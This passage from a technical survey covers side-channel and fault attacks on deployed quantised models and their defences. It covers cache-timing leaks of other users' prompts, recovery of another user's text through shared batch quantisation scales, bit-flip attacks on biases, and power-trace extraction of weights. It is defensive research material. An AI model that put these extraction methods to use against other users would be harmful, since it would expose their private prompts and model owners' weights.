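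### Delaying fast replies

A provider could instead keep one shared cache and delay each fast reply to take as long as a slow one. This would still save computation, but users would no longer get faster answers. The delay hides a match from an attacker who times only the guess. However, requests queued behind the guess still run sooner when it matches, and Sun and Xiao could detect the match from those requests with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle servers.

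Adding a random delay to every reply works only if the delays are very large. Suppose the attacker compares k requests before the guess with k after it, a match moves the second group forward by a time s, and the random delays have standard deviation σ. If the server's own timing noise is negligible, the attacker's advantage is at least

2Φ(s√k / (2√2 σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. KVGov's optional noise has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which almost completely stopped a timing attack in Addagada's simulation. But if a match moves the later requests by a full step of 156 milliseconds, the formula gives an advantage of 0.994 with just one request on each side. Reducing it to 0.1 against eight requests on each side would take delays with a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds.

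### Why users cannot keep the savings secretly

Sun and Xiao argue that this problem affects any defence that lets users benefit from each other's cached text, because a benefit that a user can observe is itself a signal. They prove a limit for accounts that stay within ordinary rate limits. If a system allows an advantage of at most ε, the average benefit that one user gets from text written by k other accounts is at most

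R × k × ε

where R is the range of possible outcomes, such as the difference between the shortest and longest waiting times. If the wait can vary by 500 milliseconds and the system allows an advantage of 0.02, text from one other account can shorten the average wait by at most 10 milliseconds. With zero leakage, the benefit is also zero.

The limit is much looser for text that thousands of accounts send, such as a popular application's standard instructions. The theorem therefore does not rule out sharing such text usefully while leaking little about any one account, but it does not show how to do so.

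The provider can reuse cached work across accounts without making replies faster. Sun and Xiao describe a server that simulates a schedule without any sharing between accounts and releases each reply at the simulated time. The GPU idles when it would have repeated cached work, which saves energy. But the server has to know how long the skipped work would have taken. If it is uncertain, it must add a time margin to every step that might contain a match, whether or not one occurs. In their illustration of a fully loaded server, these margins cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and then keep accumulating.

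One recommended defense is to keep separate caches for any users who should not learn about each other, including users behind the same account. An application that knows who its customers are would have to pass that information to the server as a salt.

### When a batch shares one scale

Separate caches do not prevent Quantamination, a leak described in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and some use dynamic quantisation, which means they calculate the scale for activations while the model runs. If one scale covers the whole batch, a large activation in one user's request changes how the server rounds the other users' activations.

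For INT8 with codes from 0 to 255, the scale and zero-point are

S = (max − min) / 255 and Z = −round(min / S)

where the maximum and minimum come from all the requests in the batch. Suppose Ben's activations range from −1 to 1.55, and one of them is 0.334. None of Ana's activations is below −1. The table shows how her largest activation affects Ben's value.

| Ana's largest activation | Shared scale | Zero-point | Ben's code | Ben's 0.334 becomes |
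|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 133 | 0.33 |
| 4.1 | 0.02 | 50 | 67 | 0.34 |
| 9.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 33 | 0.32 |

Ben sent the same request each time, but his result depends on Ana's request. In the first row, her activations fall within his range, so they have no effect. A real network has many layers, each with its own scale, and the small differences combine to change the probabilities in Ben's reply. If Ben can run the same model himself, he can pair his request with different guesses for Ana's text and look for the one that reproduces the reply he received.

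Foerster and colleagues recovered text this way from three small language models with 1 million to 135 million weights. Each batch contained one attacker and one victim, and the attacker saw only the probability of the most likely next token. In the runs that finished within four hours, they recovered 99.6 to 100 per cent of the tokens. On text similar to the models' training data, they tested an average of 424 to 1,343 candidates per token, compared with about 25,000 for a random search. When they used a model trained on children's stories to recover news text, only 8 of 100 runs finished in time.

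With handwritten digits, the attack identified the victim's exact image in all 20 trials on each of two deep networks when the attacker's collection included that image. Without the exact image, the attacker guessed the digit correctly only 10 to 16 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 10 per cent expected by chance.

No one has demonstrated the attack on a commercial service, where it would face much more noise. Foerster and colleagues accepted a guess only if the logarithm of the probability matched to within 0.000001. When they sent one prompt 20 times to a public service with random sampling nominally turned off, the probabilities varied noticeably between runs. Larger batches would also add noise, although an attacker could fill all the other places in the batch with copies of one request.

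The risk depends on the settings as well as the software. The table shows what Foerster and colleagues reported in April 2026. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Software | Setting | Scale for activations | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | FP8 conversion at run time | one for the batch, by default | yes |
| SGLang | FP8, "per-tensor" option | one for the batch | yes |
| ONNX Runtime | dynamic INT8 | one for the batch, by default | yes |
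| PyTorch | dynamic FP8 or INT8 with the per-tensor observer | one for the batch, by default | yes |
| vLLM | FP8 or INT8 models prepared with llm-compressor | one per token | no |
| SGLang | standard INT8 modes, or FP8 "per-row" option | one per token | no |
| DeepSpeed | ZeroQuant INT8 | one per token | no |
| TensorRT-LLM | default FP8 and INT8 modes | fixed before deployment | no |

Methods that quantise only the weights are also unaffected, because they leave the activations in a wider format.

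Calculating a separate scale for each request, or for each token, removes the dependence. In the example, Ben's own range always gives a scale of 0.01, so his value always becomes 0.33. Unlike separate caches, this does not have to slow the server down. Foerster and colleagues note that per-token scales are usually more accurate, and can be faster on a GPU because the processor does not have to find the largest value across the batch.

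Static quantisation also works, because the engineer sets the scale from sample data before deployment. With a fixed scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of 50, Ben's value becomes 0.34 whatever Ana sends. But a fixed scale cannot adapt, so the server clips any activation beyond the expected range. Neither remedy stops requests in a batch from interacting in other ways. In some mixture-of-experts models, for example, requests compete for places in the same subnetwork, and earlier research that Foerster and colleagues cite used this competition to steal another user's prompt.

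## Which protections still work after compression and mapping, and how can that be tested?

A protection keeps working only if the assumptions behind it about number formats, program code and memory traffic hold for the deployed model. Several fault defences fail because their designers expected attackers to target the 8-bit weights, and one leakage defence failed because of the instructions that implemented it. Engineers therefore have to test the compiled model on the device that will run it, and repeat some of those tests whenever they change the model, the compiler or the server settings.

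### Limiting the size of an error

Range restriction clips any activation outside its normal range, which can stop an enormous value from spreading through a floating-point model. Abumandour and colleagues tested a version called Ranger against CoarseHammer, their attack on a quantised model's biases and normalisation weights. Ranger sets each layer's limit at the largest value the layer produces on a fifth of the training data. It left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six classifiers.

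Ranger made no difference because INT8 inference already clips each layer's output to a fixed range. In 91 per cent of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the same as that range. A flipped high bit in a bias pushes its channel to one end of the range, which Ranger allows.

Tighter limits helped on only one network. When each channel had its own limit at every step up to the final scores, CoarseHammer still succeeded in 96.8 to 100 per cent of runs on five classifiers, but its success rate on ResNet50 fell from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent.

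Weight scaling reduces the error in the weight itself. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divide by it after reading them back. The constant is

c = t / (largest weight magnitude in the layer)

where t is just below the largest number the format can hold. Suppose an 8-bit format covers −2 to 1.98 and a layer's largest weight is 0.5. With t = 1.97, c is 3.94. Flipping the top bit changes the stored number by 2 with or without scaling, but after the division the weight is wrong by only 0.51.

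The researchers flipped an average of one bit in 10,000 in an 8-bit ResNet50. Scaling raised accuracy under these faults from 14.4 to 68.8 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent without faults. Their results table lists the lower-scoring version with t = 1.0, so its weights may not be entirely unscaled. Dividing every weight takes time. In a ReLU network, the program can divide the final scores instead, but this lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.6 to 54.1 per cent, which the researchers attribute to rounding.

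Ordinary INT8 models would probably gain much less. The format in the experiment had the same range for every layer, so layers with small weights used only part of it. The usual INT8 scheme sets each layer's scale from its largest weight, so the weights already fill the range. The floating-point results also assume that the top exponent bit never flips, which excludes the most destructive fault.

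### Detecting a corrupted model

DeepDyve runs a small checker model beside the main one. If their answers differ, it runs the main model again. This can correct a brief computation error, which is unlikely to happen twice, but not a flipped bit in memory, which is still there on the second run.

Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a checker half the size of the main model. Before the attack, DeepDyve raised false alarms on 9 per cent of inputs. After 20 bit flips in each model, it flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs, but running the corrupted main model again did not restore the correct answers. The test was harsh, because DeepDyve's designers assumed that the checker would stay intact. But the second run would use the same damaged parameters even if the checker were intact. The alarms are still useful if the operator responds to a sudden increase by reloading the model from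 a clean copy.

Other defences check the stored weights with a checksum, a short number that the program calculates from the data and later recalculates to see whether it has changed. A simple version for the small INT8 classifier could store one parity bit for every 64 weights, recording whether the number of ones among their top bits is odd or even. This would take 1,209 bits, or about 0.2 per cent of the space the weights occupy. The check would detect a single flipped top bit in a group, but it would miss two, because they cancel out, and any flips in lower bits.

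The RADAR defence mainly protects the top bits of INT8 weights, because gradient searches almost always target them. The CoarseHammer attack does not need to flip any of those bits. Abumandour and colleagues find similar gaps in other defences. One error-correcting scheme leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected, and HASHTAG checks only the layers that a gradient search would attack. Storing weights as single bits raised the average number of flips that a gradient search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but it did not change the wide tensors.

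Protecting those tensors need not take much memory. The classifier has 346 biases, which occupy 1,384 bytes at 32 bits each. Storing two more copies and taking a majority vote on each bit would add 2,768 bytes, about 3.5 per cent of the space for all its parameters. This estimate covers only storage, and an attacker who flipped the same bit in two of the three copies would still change the result of the vote.

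Checks on stored parameters also miss bit flips in compiled code, page tables and the KV cache, and errors in weights on their way to the chip. BitShield protects programs produced by deep-learning compilers, but not models running in general frameworks such as PyTorch. Preventing bit flips protects more of these targets. Citadel does this by keeping different programs' data physically apart in memory, which uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average. Abumandour and colleagues expect Citadel to stop any Rowhammer attack between processes.

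### The cost of checking all memory traffic

Some secure accelerators encrypt the model's data in external memory and check a hash of each block they read. This can protect biases as well as weights, but the overhead depends on the mapping. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) simulates an accelerator of this kind that also sends memory requests at a constant rate, so that an observer cannot tell busy layers from quiet ones. The chip sends fake requests when it has nothing to fetch, and waits when it needs more data than the rate allows.

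The best block size depends on how the compiler divides each layer into tiles. The first layer of the example classifier writes 16,384 bytes, which need 256 hashes if each covers 64 bytes and 16 if each covers 1,024. But with the larger blocks, the accelerator has to load and check all 1,024 bytes even if a tile uses only 100 of them. Choosing the block size for each layer separately cut memory traffic by 29.1 per cent on a simulated cloud accelerator and 31.2 per cent on a smaller one for edge devices.

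The request rate must stay constant across the whole model, because a rate that changed from layer to layer would reveal the layers again. The compiler can reduce the waste by fetching data for a later layer while the current one is computing, which replaces fake requests with useful ones. The table gives the savings from each stage.

| Stage | Cloud: time | Cloud: energy | Edge: time | Edge: energy |
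|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mapping, block size and request rate | −20.5% | −24% | −8.4% | −19% |
| Rescheduling the memory transfers | a further −9.1% | a further −13.8% | a further −12.2% | a further −13.1% |

If the second saving applies to the time left after the first, the total reduction is about 28 per cent for the cloud design and 20 per cent for the edge design. The starting point was already a protected accelerator, so these figures measure only the part of the security overhead that comes from an unsuitable mapping. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 32-bit data. An INT8 model moves a quarter as many bytes, so its best mapping and request rate would probably be different. A constant request rate does not hide the total running time, and it was not designed to protect against power measurements.

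### How random skipping exposed the weights

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects first-layer weights from CPA by randomly skipping some input pixels. The program always processes the pixels that the model's owner has marked as most important for accuracy, and skips each of the others with a set probability. As a result, the timing of a weight's calculation and the weights included in the running sum vary between power traces. If ten skippable pixels come before the target weight, each with an even chance of being skipped, any particular pattern of skips appears on average in one trace in 1,024.

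MACPruning has a weakness because the program decides what to do at each pixel, and the decision affects its power use. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) reimplemented MACPruning, because the original code was not public, and ran it on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The power trace showed different patterns for important pixels, unimportant pixels that the program processed, and pixels it skipped. An attacker who recognises these patterns knows which pixels contributed to each sum and can realign the traces.

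The researchers attacked seven weights in each of five neurons in an 8-bit network, using 50,000 traces. Of the 35 weights, 25 belonged to important pixels. With MACPruning on, ordinary CPA recovered three of those 25, but it recovered 24 after the researchers sorted and realigned the traces. They could not recover the remaining weight from an unprotected network either, so MACPruning gave almost no protection in this test. They also recovered the ten weights for unimportant pixels, because the processor leaked information about each one while handling the next pixel. However, they assumed the attacker already knew the weights before each target, which makes the task easier than extracting a whole layer.

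Casalino and colleagues argue that a version without branches would fail too, although they did not test one. The important pixels are the ones the program never skips. An unimportant pixel with an even chance of being skipped would go 20 inferences without being skipped only about once in a million times, so a small number of traces would be enough to identify the important ones.

### Masking, and a substitute for the Edge TPU

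Masking splits each secret value into random shares, none of which reveals the value on its own. To mask the weight 42 in 8-bit arithmetic, a program could draw the random number 200 and store the shares 200 and 98. They add up to 298, which is 42 after subtracting 256. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the program multiplies each share separately and keeps the last eight bits, which gives 88 and 38. These add up to 126, the correct product. Because the program draws new shares for every inference, the power used to process either share does not depend on the weight.

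Quantisation makes this kind of masking easier because integer addition wraps around exactly, whereas floating-point addition rounds. ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the sum, which neither share contains, so the program has to use a longer procedure. Casalino and colleagues describe the overhead of masking as quadratic. To multiply two masked numbers, the program must multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes four multiplications with two shares each and nine with three.

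A compiler can also undo masking by accident. Some designs combine the shares with exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If the compiler reuses one register for both shares, the number of bits that switch when the second share overwrites the first equals the Hamming weight of the secret. A masked program therefore needs retesting after every compilation, even if its source code hasn't changed.

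Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, cannot run the usual masking schemes because its proprietary compiler accepts only 8-bit tensors and a fixed list of operations, and does not support branches. In *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, Dubey and Aysu (2025) instead train several versions of each protected layer, and the device picks one at random for each inference. With two protected layers and two versions of each, the device can run four different networks. Training also mixes the versions at random so that each one works with every version of the next layer, and an extra term in the loss keeps the weights of a layer's versions far apart.

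The table gives the cost of this defence relative to the unprotected models.

| Network | Versions per layer | Inference time | Model size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | 3.43 times | 2.29 times | +0.6 points |
| Digit classifier | 8 | 5.14 times | 4.33 times | −0.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 2 | 2.58 times | 2.06 times | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.17 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

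Inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long across all the tested settings. Protecting only two layers of EfficientNet kept the model small but tripled its running time.

This defence is weaker than masking because each inference still uses an ordinary, complete set of weights. The random choice adds variation to the measurements, but they still depend on the weights. If an attacker could tell which version ran, they might sort the traces by version and attack each group separately, much as Casalino and colleagues sorted theirs. This is an inference from the two studies.

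### What a leakage test can prove

Dubey and Aysu measured their defence with a fixed-versus-random test. The tester records one group of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs, then compares the two groups at each moment of the calculation using

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

where m is a group's average measurement, v its variance and n its number of traces. Testers usually treat a value above 4.5, in either direction, as evidence of leakage.

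The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the two averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 traces per group, t is about 2.2 and the device passes, but with 10,000 per group, t is about 7.1 and the same device fails. A pass therefore means only that the test detected no leakage with that many traces, and an attacker may collect more.

In a test of the digit classifier with 100,000 traces, using two versions per layer reduced the second layer's highest t-value from 312 to 101, still far above the threshold. The first layer's barely changed, from 155 to 152. Dubey and Aysu attribute this to the first layer's direct dependence on the input, which their defence does not hide. Failing the test therefore does not prove that an attacker can recover the weights, because the test detects anything that varies with the input.

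With eight versions and a much stronger push to keep them apart, the second layer's peak fell to just above 4.5 and the first layer's to 42. But that test used only 20,000 traces, and t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a peak of 4.5 would be about 10 with 100,000. The defence still helped, but less than the raw figures suggest.

The test also compares only averages. Masked shares can have the same average for every secret even though their combination depends on the secret, so a masked device can pass the test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who analyses several moments together. Similarly, MACPruning looked effective against ordinary CPA but failed once the attackers adapted to it. A useful evaluation therefore includes attacks designed for the defence as well as a general leakage test.

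### How many faults to inject

Statistical fault injection, the random sampling behind the pruning results, gives more precise estimates with larger samples. Abumandour and colleagues ran CoarseHammer 1,000 times on each classifier, so its 89.8 per cent success rate on ResNet50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87.8 to 91.5 per cent. They ran it only 200 times on each language model, so the lowest success rate among those models, 81.5 per cent, has a wider interval of about 75.5 to 86.3 per cent.

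A test of 1,537 flips, the earlier sample size for a margin of 2.5 percentage points, can still miss many harmful bits. If none of those flips causes a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the example classifier, which has 618,880 weight bits, that would mean about 1,200 harmful bits, and an attacker needs only a few.

The tester also learns little about the biases by sampling the whole model, because they hold only 11,072 of the classifier's 629,952 parameter bits and would receive about 27 of the 1,537 flips. Testing the biases separately with the same margin of error takes about 1,350 flips, and for such a small network it may be simpler to flip all 11,072 bits one at a time. To estimate the risk from a deliberate attack, the tester also has to search for the worst combinations of flips across all tensors.

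### Proving that no flip changes an answer

Formal verification can prove, without sampling, that no bit flip of a certain kind changes a network's answer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called BFAVerifier. For example, flipping one bit of an INT8 weight with the code 50 gives either −78 or a value between 18 and 114. BFAVerifier replaces the weight with those two ranges and calculates how far each later neuron's output could move. If the right class must still have the highest score, no single flip of that weight can change the answer.

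When the calculated limits are too loose to settle the question, BFAVerifier splits the ranges into smaller ones. If that also fails, it turns the problem into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can decide this problem exactly, given enough time.

One to four bit flips in an 8-bit parameter can occur in 162 ways. Checking each possibility separately took about 488 GPU hours for the 8-bit digit classifiers, compared with 15 for BFAVerifier, which saves computation by working with ranges.

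Zhang and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to about six million parameters. In the 8-bit digit classifiers, they proved 99 per cent of the sampled parameters safe against one bit flip on unaltered images. The share fell to 95 per cent when they allowed up to four bit flips in the parameter and larger changes to the image.

A network can be unsafe even when nearly all its parameters are safe. The researchers also checked 8-bit networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. On average, between 98.0 and 99.9 per cent of parameters were safe, depending on the property. But of 165 combinations of network, property and number of flips, BFAVerifier proved only 14 safe, found a successful attack in 133 and timed out on 18.

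The proofs cover much less than a complete deployed model. They apply to a chosen set of inputs and to flips in one parameter at a time, whereas a typical successful CoarseHammer run flips several. They also assume biases have the same bit width as weights, which excludes the 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer attacks. Zhang and colleagues say BFAVerifier could handle mixed widths and convolutions but expect its bounds to be looser for convolutional networks. Their main tests used fully connected networks that convert the stored integers back to floating point, so the proofs do not directly cover the rounding and clipping of an integer-only chip.

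### Which tests to repeat after a change

The pairings in the table are an inference from the published experiments, not requirements from a standard or official guide.

| Change | What it can alter | Tests it makes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Bit width or scale | the damage from each flip, the share of bits in wide tensors, and the arithmetic that leaks | separate fault injection into weights, biases, normalisation weights and scales; a search for the worst flips; a new leakage test and weight-recovery attack; formal verification if the network is small enough |
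| Pruning | redundancy, running time, and the data that locate weights | fault injection into weights and position data, with results per fault and per image; a check that timing and memory traffic do not vary with the input |
| Compiler or its settings | machine code, register use, fusion and tiling | bit flips and instruction skips in the new program; leakage tests of the new program, especially if it uses masking; a new memory trace |
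| Device or mapping | the errors that memory tends to produce, error correction, and the number of weights in use at once | fault tests on the actual memory and processor; power and electromagnetic measurements of the whole chip and of small areas; timing tests |
| Batching | shared scales, competition between requests, and reply times | the same request alongside different neighbours, with a comparison of both outputs and timing |
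| Cache policy | whose text can match, and how many requests read one block | timing tests between accounts under light and heavy load, including requests queued behind a guess; deliberate corruption of a shared block to see whether the server detects it |
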